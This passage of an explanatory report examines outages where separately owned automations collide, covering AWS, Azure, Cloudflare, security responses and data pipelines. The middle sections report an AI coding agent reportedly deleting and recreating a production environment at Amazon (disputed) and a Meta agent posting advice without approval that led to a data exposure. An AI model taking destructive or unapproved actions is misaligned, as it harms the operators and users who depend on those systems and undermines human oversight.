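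The health check results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept withdrawing and restoring the same capacity. This extra work slowed the health checks. The delays triggered another automation, which moves traffic out of a zone that appears to have failed. This keeps customers connected when a zone really has failed, but here it took working capacity out of service, and some applications did not have enough left to handle their traffic.

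AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic move between zones, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

The failed health checks also affected Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. Starting at 7:04 a.m., they caused some of Lambda's internal servers to be terminated. Terminating a server that fails its checks is reasonable when a replacement is available, but EC2 still had trouble providing new ones. Engineers held back less urgent work until Lambda had enough capacity again at 11:27 a.m.

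Redshift, a database service for analysing large amounts of data, had a similar problem. The machines in a Redshift cluster use credentials that expire unless refreshed. When credentials expired during the outage, Redshift's automation began replacing the affected machines. The replacements needed new EC2 servers, so they stalled and left the clusters in a "modifying" state in which customers could not run queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 a.m., but the last of these clusters did not return until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 26 hours after Redshift had regained its connection to DynamoDB.

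### Which stages crossed ownership lines

The first stage of the outage was a fault in one team's system, not a collision between owners. The two Enactors are copies of one component in one service, with the same task. In SiliconANGLE, Vaccaro describes them as "two independent systems" that were each working correctly. AWS also writes that the Enactors operate independently, but it means that one copy can continue if another fails. AWS calls the race condition a "latent defect". Someone who read only DynamoDB's own records could find the fault, because those records would show an old plan replacing a newer one.

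The later stages are better examples of a collision across owners. Someone reading only the load balancers' records would see that they removed a server after it failed a health check, as the rule requires. Someone reading only Redshift's records would see that it ordered a replacement after a credential expired. To understand why these actions did harm, an investigator would also need to know that new servers were waiting for network settings, or that EC2 could not supply new servers.

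Even these stages do not fit the definition perfectly, because DWFM and Network Manager were overloaded, which no owner wants. AWS also doesn't say which teams own which systems, so ownership here is inferred from the division into services. The outage shows how separately run services can make each other's problems worse, but all of these services belong to the company's infrastructure operations, so it did not involve departments with different goals, such as security and finance.

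### Amazon's remedies

AWS announced a remedy for each of the main stages.

| Stage | Remedy |
|---|---|
| An Enactor applies an old plan and the clean-up deletes it | Switch off the Planner and Enactors worldwide. Before switching them on again, fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans |
| DWFM cannot renew its leases after DynamoDB recovers | Add tests that exercise DWFM's recovery process |
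| Network Manager falls behind | Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue |
| Failed health checks remove working capacity | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when traffic moves between zones |

The last remedy limits the damage from misleading health checks but does not make the checks more accurate. AWS listed no measure that would make the checks wait for a new server's network settings, or that would stop Redshift from starting a replacement when EC2 cannot provide one. AWS said it would keep looking for improvements, so it may have made such changes since. Still, each announced remedy changes a single service, although much of the damage came from one service's automation relying on another.

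### Azure Front Door and later Microsoft outages

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) is Microsoft's own account of the October 2025 failure at Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications from more than 210 locations. On 7 October, a customer's settings change triggered a defect that produced faulty metadata, the internal form of those settings. A protection system, which releases each change in stages and stops it if servers become unhealthy, correctly blocked the faulty metadata.

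On 9 October, engineers cleaned up the blocked metadata manually, which bypassed the protection system. The metadata spread to more locations, where it triggered a dormant defect and crashed the software that handles customers' traffic. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, a copy of Microsoft's timeline, the clean-up began at 07:30 UTC, the first customers noticed problems twenty minutes later, and the incident ended at 16:00. The incident mainly affected Europe and Africa.

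Vaccaro writes that the clean-up "worked as designed", but Tiwari and colleagues say this only of the protection system. People also chose to bypass a safeguard to carry out the clean-up, and the whole incident took place within one service, so it was not a collision. As in the AWS outage, though, a clean-up did the final damage. In each case, engineers or software treated something as left over when it could still affect live traffic. Microsoft now sends clean-ups through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

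On 29 October, other faulty metadata passed every health check because the processing step that crashed ran after a delay. By then the system had saved the faulty version as the "last known good" copy it keeps for recovery. Microsoft removed the delay, so that each stage can detect such a problem within ten seconds. It also slowed the worldwide release of a change to about 45 minutes, up from five to ten.

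Two outages in September 2026 more closely resembled the later stages of the AWS outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes how, on 30 September, a temporary pause on network gateway updates expired. Many updates resumed at once and overloaded a shared control service, which an earlier change had already slowed. The update process was supposed to restart one gateway of a redundant pair, wait until it was healthy and then restart the other. But a restarted gateway counted as healthy before it had loaded its routing settings, so the process restarted the second one too early. Some customers lost their connections because neither gateway had its settings. After about thirty minutes, the gateways fell back on locally stored copies of the settings.

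The day before, a routine deployment in Microsoft's Sweden Central region cleared an internal service's caches at a busy time. Two defects made the effect worse, and traffic to a second service rose to about twenty times its normal level. Instances of the second service could no longer connect to their database, although the database itself was healthy. Their health check required such a connection, so an automation restarted them, which left fewer instances to handle the load. Engineers added instances and computing power without success. Recovery began more than five and a half hours after customers first had problems, when engineers changed the health check to no longer depend on a remote connection.

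Both incidents involved ordinary defects as well as interactions between automations. They also show that a health check can mislead whether it passes or fails. The gateways passed theirs too early, while the instances in Sweden failed theirs because of a problem that restarting them could not solve.

### Disputed reports about AI agents at Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to outages at AWS. In the main case, a 13-hour disruption in December 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted and recreated an environment. The Standard identifies the agent as Kiro, which engineers had allowed to make certain changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter and says the disruption mainly affected China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided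 to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the reported outages also involved a second agent, Amazon Q Developer. The agents reportedly had operator-level permissions, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review their changes.

Amazon attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

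The two accounts of the December disruption agree that AI tools were involved and that access rights were a problem. They differ on whether the agent's decision was also a cause, and Amazon told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Excessive permissions made the deletion possible but do not explain why the agent chose it. AWS may never publish a detailed technical account, because it commits to public summaries only for issues with broad and significant customer impact. Both accounts describe one agent acting on one environment, and neither mentions an automation belonging to another team.

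A second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's first public rebuttal to about 20 February and its second to 11 March. In one of the incidents, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and customers could not check out or see prices (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the business. The briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

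*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that someone deleted the reference to AI from an Amazon document before the meeting it was prepared for. In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the website's infrastructure, said that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

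Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed incorrect advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have too wide an effect. Amazon also said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and it denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The leaked documents are some evidence that managers saw a wider pattern, but they do not show that an agent acted on its own. In the one incident Amazon describes, a person made the change, so the tool was not acting as an automation.

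Published accounts up to early October 2026 appear to contain no confirmed production incident in which an AI agent collided with another team's automation. Such an incident might be hard to confirm, since even an outage involving only one AI tool can lead to a public dispute about its role.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts a related kind of outage. Hochstein is responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should respond first to operational alerts and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein expects such agents to repair many faults, but eventually to face one they do not understand and make it worse before anyone intervenes. People would then have to untangle the original fault from the agents' changes, possibly while the agents continued to make more. Agents that kept trying different repairs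 would be harder to work around than the single fixed-rule automation that engineers switched off to restore capacity in the AWS outage.

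## Security: when a protective action disables or is undone by another process

The automations that worsened the AWS outage all belonged to infrastructure operations, which tries to keep systems reachable. Security automations belong to a department with a different goal, and their responses often make a system unreachable on purpose.

Security automations collide easily with other processes, partly because they act before anyone can consult other teams. They also hold wide permissions. According to AWS, its ready-made runbook for isolating a suspect server, AWSSupport-ContainEC2Instance, needs 45 permissions, 27 of them to make changes, and could disrupt other workloads in the same account. Security automations also change access that other processes often depend on, and those dependencies may not be written down. If a nightly job signs in with a shared password, for example, the dependence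 can stay hidden until the password changes. A change to access can also cause failures far from where it was made, as when a change to database permissions set off the 2025 Cloudflare outage. No published count shows that security automations collide more often than others, so the claim rests on how they work.

### Isolating a server that an autoscaler then replaces

Companies often run servers in a scaling group, a set of interchangeable servers that an autoscaler keeps at the right size. Suppose operations owns the autoscaler and security owns a script that responds to intrusions. An intrusion can then lead to this sequence:

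1. The security script blocks the server's network traffic but leaves the server running, so that investigators can examine its memory and disk.
2. The server can no longer answer its health checks.
3. The autoscaler treats the server as broken, terminates it and starts a replacement.
4. The contents of the memory are lost, and so is the disk if the server's settings delete the two together.

The autoscaler treats any server that fails its health checks as broken, but an isolated server fails them because security has cut it off. The autoscaler builds the replacement from the same template, so the intruder may be able to get in the same way again. Security's log records the isolation as successful, and operations' log records the replacement as a successful repair.

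AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling instance lifecycle* confirms that the autoscaler terminates and replaces a server after a set number of failed checks. Alert Logic, a security company, warns its customers about the whole sequence and tells them to detach the server from its group first. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* gives the same advice for its own service, because otherwise the group may re-create the server before the investigation ends. These sources are instructions rather than incident reports, and none names a company that lost evidence this way, but the warnings suggest that the sequence is easy to set off.

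AWS's guide to security incidents (2024) recommends that responders work in a fixed order. They first record the server's details, then turn on termination protection, set the disks to persist after the server is terminated, and label the server as quarantined. Next they copy the disk and the memory. They then detach the server from its scaling group and load balancers, and finally isolate it. They must copy the memory before isolating the server because isolation or a shutdown can destroy data in memory that a disk copy may miss.

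Responders can also put the server on standby, which keeps it in the group but out of service. The autoscaler doesn't run health checks on standby servers, according to AWS's *Why didn’t Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling stop an unhealthy instance?* The ContainEC2Instance runbook does this and adjusts the group's minimum size before it changes the network rules.

Both methods protect the evidence but can affect operations. Google Cloud notes that its group stays one server smaller until someone resizes it, and AWS warns that its runbook may affect how the group scales. Losing a server could matter if the service is already busy.

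Another team's automation could also undo the isolation. ContainEC2Instance briefly gives the server a network rule that admits all incoming traffic, then replaces it with the restrictive one. Suppose a compliance automation restores a server's approved network rules whenever it finds the server open to all traffic. It could detect the open server but act only after the restrictive rule is in place, overwriting that rule with the approved ones and reconnecting the intruder. This example is invented, but it follows the same pattern as the delayed Enactor at AWS, which overwrote a newer plan with an older one.

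### Changed credentials and locked accounts

Companies regularly change, or rotate, passwords and keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. If a scheduled job still has the old password, it fails to sign in and tries again. Another automation, the lockout rule, counts failed sign-ins and locks the account to stop password guessing, but it can't distinguish the job's retries from an attacker's guesses. Microsoft lists old passwords in applications and services among the most common innocent causes of lockouts, and gives a default limit of five failed attempts in two minutes.

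Suppose security rotates a password that three departments' reporting jobs share. Each job retries the old password once a minute, and the jobs start 20 seconds apart. Attempts fail at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, and the fifth locks the account, although no job has failed more than twice. A fourth job that already has the new password can't sign in either, and its owner sees the system reject a correct password. Microsoft recommends that as few applications and services as possible share an account.

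An AWS identity can hold two access keys at once, so a team can issue a new key, move its jobs to it and then deactivate the old one. According to AWS, a team can reactivate a deactivated key but cannot recover a deleted one. Waiting before deleting the old key lets the team find forgotten jobs when they fail, while it can still reactivate the key. The wait has to cover the least frequent job, since one that runs once a quarter may not fail for three months.

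An automation that removes unused keys caused a much larger outage at Microsoft on 15 March 2021. *Notification* (Turscak, 2021) reproduces the company's preliminary analysis. Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's sign-in service, signs the tokens that prove who a user is, and applications check each signature against a published list of keys. One key had been marked "retain" for longer than usual because a complex migration between clouds needed it, but a bug made the automation ignore the mark and remove the key.

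At 19:00 UTC the published list changed. Applications that picked up the new list stopped trusting tokens signed with the missing key, and people lost access to services including Teams, Office and Xbox Live. Engineers restored the list at 21:05, but applications had stored copies of the faulty one. The last storage services did not recover until 09:25 the next morning. Microsoft had been building a backup sign-in system, but it did not help because it could issue tokens but not validate them.

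This was only partly a collision, because a bug also kept the automation from doing what its owner intended, like a cost agent that ignores a "do not delete" label. But the bug caused no outage until another project needed an old key for longer than usual.

In April 2025, a Microsoft security precaution locked customers out of their own accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes a statement Microsoft support sent to customers, which says the company had found some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs. These tokens keep a user signed in without a new password check. Microsoft invalidated them to protect the users, but this inadvertently generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, then blocked accounts it considered at risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update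 is locking users out of their accounts* reports lockouts at various organisations.

People outside Microsoft had difficulty establishing the cause. The blogger, whose account was blocked, found in the audit log that an unfamiliar component called MACE Credential Revocation had changed the account's token settings early on 19 April. Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to 20 April, and the blogger's service health page showed nothing about the problem. According to TechRadar, Microsoft also gave users differing explanations.

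The blocking worked as designed, but it responded to false alerts that Microsoft had not intended the invalidation to raise, so this case is only partly a collision. The author unblocked the account by resetting its password. If scheduled jobs also use the account, the reset could start retries that lock it again.

### Several response agents and one alert

Security's own automations can also interfere with each other. In August 2026, James Robinson, the security chief of Netskope, told the trade publication CRN that he thinks it increasingly likely that every analyst who handles security alerts will run several agents (Alspach). When an employee reports a suspected phishing email, six agents might then contact the analyst at once to offer help. This is a forecast, not an incident, and Netskope sells security software.

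Six offers of help would be confusing but fairly harmless, but the danger is greater if the agents also act. In an invented example, one agent deletes every copy of a phishing email from the company's mailboxes. A second agent searches the mailboxes to see who received the email, finds no copies and closes the case as a false alarm. Nobody then checks whether an employee clicked on the link. Both agents share the goal of protecting the company, so this is miscoordination in the sense of Hammond and colleagues. It would cross departmental lines only if another function, such as an IT help desk, owned one of the agents.

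Robinson suggests borrowing collision detection from early Ethernet networks, in which computers shared a cable. If two transmitted at once, they detected the clash, stopped and tried again after random delays. Similarly, an agent would recognise that another had claimed the incident, asked for evidence or started a response. But agents need to claim an incident before they act on it, because they may be unable to restore what they delete, whereas a garbled message can be resent. Checking for a claim and making one must also be a single step. Otherwise two agents can both find the incident unclaimed, just as the operations and cost agents both counted two replicas.

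Alspach quotes two other suppliers with different solutions. Khiro Mishra, head of the security company Shieldient, recommends giving each agent as narrow a task as possible. This would stop six agents from doing the same job, but it would not fix the invented phishing example, where deleting emails and investigating them are already separate jobs and still clash. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture would use the system that already settles overlaps between human analysts, including whose action takes priority. That could resolve the phishing example, but it would not prevent an autoscaler from deleting an isolated server unless operations connected the autoscaler to security's system.

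### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent contributed to a data exposure at Meta. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal documents, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the employee acted on the flawed advice, and that engineers without authorisation then had access to large amounts of data for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the incident but said that no user data was mishandled.

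This was not a collision in the sense used here. The agent posted without approval and gave bad advice, so examining that agent alone could reveal the fault. A person made the harmful change, and the reports mention no second automation. The case resembles the Amazon incident in which an engineer followed advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. In both cases, limiting the AI tool's permissions might not have helped, because an employee carried out the advice.

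### Speed against coordination

Coordination takes time that an intruder can use. AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* warns that failing to isolate a server quickly may let the intrusion spread or lead to data loss. Preserving evidence can also delay isolation. A second AWS runbook, AWS-QuarantineEC2Instance, waits for a disk copy to finish before it cuts the network, according to AWS, so an intruder may stay connected in the meantime. Google Cloud says that attackers who realise they have been discovered may delete data or destroy workloads.

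A rough calculation shows when it is worth waiting. Let q be the probability that an alert is real and h the damage that a real intruder does per minute. Let p be the probability that an uncoordinated response causes a collision, and L the cost of that collision. If consulting other teams takes t minutes and would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile when

q × h × t < p × L

Suppose q is one half, h is $2,000, p is 10 percent and L is $50,000. Waiting costs an expected $1,000 a minute and avoids an expected loss of $5,000, so security can justify waiting up to five minutes before isolating the server. Isolation might reduce h to $10. If p and L are the same for deleting the server, the deletion can then wait up to 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. Companies seldom know these figures, but the calculation shows why a quick, reversible action makes it safer to postpone a permanent one.

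| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a server | Usually, although AWS warns that restoring the old settings may fail | No, apart from the short time needed to remove it from its scaling group |
| Deactivate a stolen access key | Yes | No |
| Delete an access key | No | Yes, once someone has deactivated it |
| Delete a server | No | Usually, once someone has isolated it |
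| Rotate or remove old keys as routine | Not always | Yes, because no attack is under way |

Deactivating a stolen key blocks its use just as deleting it does, so immediate deletion adds little protection unless the intruder can reactivate the key, for example through a stolen administrator account. Isolation can also be incomplete. AWS notes that changing a server's network rules blocks new connections but does not close existing ones. Google Cloud considers immediate deletion of a workload acceptable when stopping the attack matters more than keeping the application running or preserving evidence.

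Reversible actions can still do harm. If security deactivates the key a payroll job uses, the job may fail and miss a deadline, even if someone reactivates the key an hour later. But teams can do much of the coordination before an attack. AWS's ContainEC2Instance runbook handles the scaling group and the isolation in a single run, so nobody has to consult operations during the incident. The runbook can do this because AWS knows how its own autoscaler behaves. It doesn't account for a customer's cost agent or payroll job, so the customer has to find those dependencies itself.

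## Data pipelines: when a valid change breaks an unseen consumer

Dependencies on data are even easier to miss than dependencies on a shared password or key. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that each read data, transform it and write a result for others to use. The program that writes a table is its producer, and the programs that read it are its consumers. For example, a sales job writes a table of orders, a finance job (both a consumer and a producer) turns the orders into daily totals, and a purchasing agent reads the totals to decide how much stock to buy.

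The sales team may not know that the purchasing agent exists. Reading a table doesn't change it, so the producer can't tell who reads it unless something records the reads. In Bernstein's terms, the producer knows its own write set but not everyone else's read sets. If staff and agents have broad read access, a new consumer can start using the table without asking anyone. Even a complete list of the order table's readers would leave out the purchasing agent, because it never reads the orders directly.

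### Undeclared consumers

Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A machine-learning model often writes its predictions to files or logs that other teams can read, and those teams start using them in their own systems without telling the model's owner. The paper calls these systems *undeclared consumers*. According to the paper, this happens because engineers on a deadline tend to use the most convenient data they can find when nothing restricts access.

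Even an improvement can harm an undeclared consumer. Suppose a demand forecast has always been 20 percent too high, so the owner of a purchasing agent has configured it to divide the forecast by 1.2. When true demand is 1,000 units, the forecast is 1,200 and the agent correctly orders 1,000. After the forecasting team fixes the error, the forecast for the same demand is 1,000 and the agent orders 833.

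Sculley and colleagues suggest that a consumer use a frozen version of its input until someone has checked the new version. The frozen copy may become outdated, though, and somebody has to maintain several versions. Freezing also protects only consumers whose owners know that the input can change. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and don't count how often undeclared consumers cause failures.

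### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, an improvement to its database permissions led much of that network to return error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day. Times are in UTC.

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file listing the traits it should consider, called features. Every five minutes, an automation built this file from a database query and sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare distributed the file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

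The query retrieved the names and types of a table's columns without specifying a database. Until that day, this made no difference because users could see column lists only in a database called "default", although they could also read the underlying tables in a second database, "r0". At 11:05, Cloudflare began making the column lists in "r0" visible too, as part of work to apply permissions and limits to each user separately. The query then returned columns from both databases, which added many duplicates to the feature file.

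The proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, and the proxy crashed because its code didn't handle the resulting error. Cloudflare writes that the number of rows "more than" doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the rest of the increase.

| Time | Event |
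|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare begins the permissions change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (the post-mortem gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the damage by making two services bypass the current proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production and distribution of new files |
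| 14:30 | A correct file is in place worldwide and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The network failed intermittently at first because the permissions change reached the database's machines gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a machine that had the change, and the network stayed down until the query ran on a machine without it and produced a good file. Once every machine had the change, the failure became constant.

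Engineers first suspected an attack, because internal errors rarely fix themselves and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks that flood a target with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting the page as well. Investigators spent more than an hour and a half on a storage service whose errors they had noticed first, but it was failing only because it relied on the proxy.

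Other automations made the problem worse. Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically attach extra information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this slowed the network's responses. After the correct file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

The proxy crashed on the oversized file, so the post-mortem doesn't support Vaccaro's claim in SiliconANGLE that it "correctly enforced its size limit and rejected" the file. A proxy that rejected the file would have kept using the previous one. The outage was only partly a collision, because although the permissions change did what its owner wanted and broke an assumption in the query, it took a defect in the proxy to turn the oversized file into an outage. Cloudflare doesn't say whether different teams owned the database, the query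 and the proxy.

Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as those from customers, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. By May 2026, it reported that it had finished the main repairs. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses harmful ones. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps the old one, and if no old one is available, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare now requires each service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. These measures mostly protect consumers from bad input. Cloudflare also introduced a company-wide list of changes, which could help the owner of an undeclared consumer notice a relevant change in time.

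### How many failures come from interactions between systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studies cross-system interaction failures, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification but the two disagree about something, such as the meaning of a value. This is close to a collision, except that the study counts software systems rather than departments and excludes competition for the same hardware.

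The researchers collected 55 public incident reports from three cloud providers: 20 recent ones from Google, 20 from Microsoft Azure, and all 15 for which AWS had published a summary. They attributed 11 of the 55, or 20 percent, to interactions between systems. These 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 of them also impaired other services.

In one Google incident, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that the User-ID system was using zero resources. An automation that sets quotas treated the zero as the expected load and reduced the system's quota. The system went down and disrupted services including YouTube and Gmail.

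Public reports seldom explain failures in technical detail, so the researchers also examined seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including the data-processing systems Spark and Hive. They found 1,428 resolved problem reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, were rated "major" or higher, and came from real use. Two people independently classified a random sample of 360 reports, of which 120 (a third) were interaction failures.

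| Part of the systems | What it covers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tables, files and streams | 61 (51%) |
| Management | Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) |
| Control | Scheduling, allocating resources and recovery | 20 (17%) |

Most of the data failures, 50 of 61, arose from information about the data, such as names, column types and file properties. For example, the storage system HDFS reports the size of a compressed file as −1. Spark's developers had assumed that no file could have a negative size, so Spark jobs failed on compressed files. They fixed this by making Spark accept −1, but any other program that reads HDFS files could still fail for the same reason. In all but one of the failures with a code fix, developers likewise changed the system that made the request rather than the one that answered it, and 40 percent of the fixes only added a check or better error handling.

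Tang and colleagues then tested whether Spark and Hive still disagreed after years of such repairs. They wrote data through one interface, read it back through another and compared the results. They tried 422 values, about half of them deliberately invalid, in three storage formats and found 15 discrepancies. They reported 13 to the developers, who acknowledged nine and confirmed two of those as bugs. The developers said special settings could resolve the others, but one Spark component alone has more than 350 settings. Both systems had extensive tests of their own, but only 6 percent of Spark's integration tests involved another system.

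A company can't use the 20 percent figure to estimate how often to expect such failures. Like Huang and colleagues' sample of metastable failures, it comes from brief public reports of mostly serious outages, and nobody knows how many interactions went well. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, finding 11 such failures would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 32 percent. The open-source figures have a different gap, because people usually report only the problems they notice. In 89 of the 120 cases, the failure caused a crash or similar problem. Only 3 of the 61 data failures produced wrong results, and Tang and colleagues warn that silent failures are probably underrepresented.

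### Loud and silent failures

The Cloudflare outage included both kinds of failure. Customers on the newer version of the proxy got error pages, which an automated test detected within minutes. The same file caused the older version to give every request a bot score of zero without producing any errors, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

The Spark–Hive test found a similar contrast between two of Spark's interfaces. When a decimal number has too many digits, one reports an error and the other stores an empty value. The error stops a job and somebody investigates, but the empty value may drop out of next month's average unnoticed.

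The tools that agents use can fail silently. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A search for "vice_president", a reasonable guess but not the supplier's term, returned zero people and no error. Two searches with a badly formatted range for company size each returned the same 160,884 records, because the service ignored the range and reported success. The long list is more dangerous than the empty result, which a careful consumer might at least question.

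A silent failure can also begin long after someone has written and tested the code. Suppose a finance report combines a table of sales by channel with a table of products bought, matching them by customer and date. One customer spends $60 online and $40 in a shop on the same day. If the customer buys one product, the report's total is $100. If the sales team later introduces bundles and the customer buys three products, each amount appears three times and the total becomes $300. *Grain Theory* (2026) explains that type checks and tests on small samples miss this kind of error, and that companies may discover the inflated figures months later in official reports. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) argues that agents that write pipeline code are good at producing code that runs, but no better than an engineer at noticing a silently wrong result.

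### Cents that become dollars

In the best-known failure over units, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one subsystem used metric units and another used US customary units. The following case is invented but involves the same mismatch.

A company has a table of what it pays for each part. The column unit_cost is in cents and holds decimal numbers, because some parts cost a fraction of a cent. The data team's cleaning agent has instructions to make the company's tables consistent. It finds that every other money column is in dollars, so it divides unit_cost by 100 and changes the column's description from "cents" to "dollars".

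The sales team's pricing agent reads the same column. It divides each value by 100 to convert cents into dollars, then adds 25 percent.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Value in unit_cost | 1,200.00 | 12.00 |
| Cost as the pricing agent reads it | $12.00 | $0.12 |
| Selling price | $15.00 | $0.15 |

The company now sells a part that costs it $12.00 for 15 cents. If customers order 2,000 overnight, it loses $23,700. Every type check passes because the column still contains decimal numbers. The pricing agent also checks that each price is higher than the cost, but it calculates both from the same wrong value, so it compares $0.15 with $0.12 and the check passes. The cleaning agent's log would show a correct conversion, and the pricing agent's log would show the usual margin.

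Real cleaning agents also make plain mistakes, which would not count as collisions. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026), researchers planted errors in data and measured how well several configurations of a language-model agent found them. The best configuration had an F1 score of 0.421 out of 1. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the agent finds. The researchers could not measure accuracy on the original data because they had no correct version to compare it with. A company that cleans its own tables usually has no correct version either.

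### What data contracts catch

A data contract is a formal agreement between a dataset's producer and its consumers about the data's structure and meaning. Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) includes sections for the columns, data quality, the responsible team and the expected level of service. A program can check the data against much of the contract.

Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, describe how this works at Bauplan, a company that sells a data platform. Each step in a pipeline declares the columns it expects and the columns it produces. The platform checks these declarations at three points:

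1. While someone is writing the code, a checking tool can find obvious mismatches.
2. Before the pipeline runs, the platform compares each step's output with what the next step needs.
3. During the run, it compares the actual data with the declaration before storing any result.

If a producer's declaration drops a column that a later step needs, the platform refuses to run the pipeline. If the code drops the column but the declaration still includes it, the platform rejects the result before storing it. Changed types and missing values are similarly easy to catch. But a contract gives little protection to consumers that haven't declared what they need.

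The currency example would pass these type checks. Montana and colleagues use a similar column, a ticket price, but record its unit only in a description, "Ticket cost (British pounds)", which a type check doesn't cover. Sculley and colleagues had warned in 2015 about storing rich information as plain numbers with no indication of what they mean.

Limits on values can help. According to Actian, a software supplier, contracts in Bitol's standard can set a minimum and a maximum for a column. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) reports a case from its authors' own work in which a negative figure for energy consumption reached financial dashboards and delayed regulatory filings by weeks. A minimum of zero would have caught that error.

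In the currency example, whether a range check catches the change depends on the width of the range. Suppose the contract allows costs from 5 cents to $5,000, so the column may contain values from 5 to 500,000. After the change, the part that costs $12.00 has the value 12, which is allowed. Only parts that cost less than $5.00 fall below the minimum. In general, a range is certain to catch a hundredfold drop only if its maximum is less than 100 times its minimum. A range from $2 to $150 meets this condition, but few companies buy only parts whose costs fall within such a narrow range.

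Checks on the whole table might not help either. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system that warns when a step removes 30 percent of the rows, increases them by 500 percent or raises the share of missing values by 20 percentage points. The currency change does none of these. A rule that compares the average value with the previous day's would raise an alarm, but the alarm might go to the data team, which would know the change was deliberate and dismiss it.

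A more reliable method is to put the unit where a program will check it. If the column is called unit_cost_cents, the cleaning agent should rename it when it converts the values. The pricing agent then can't find its column and stops with an error instead of failing silently. But if the cleaning agent converts the values without renaming the column, the check passes even though the name is wrong.

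### What lineage records add

A lineage record shows which programs read and wrote each table or column, so it can reveal consumers that no contract covers. Before converting unit_cost, the cleaning agent or its owner could look up the column's readers, find the pricing agent and ask the sales team which unit that agent expects. The lineage record would not contain the answer because it does not show how a program interprets the data it reads.

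Lineage also helps trace a failure to its cause. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) observes that a symptom usually appears several steps away from its cause. An investigator who starts with the 15-cent price can follow the lineage record back to unit_cost and see that the cleaning agent changed it the evening before.

| Change | Would a data contract catch it? | What would lineage show? |
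|---|---|---|
| A producer drops a column | Yes, if the consumer has declared that it needs the column | Which consumers will fail |
| Cents become dollars | Not by type; a limit on values might | That the pricing agent reads the column, but not which unit it expects |
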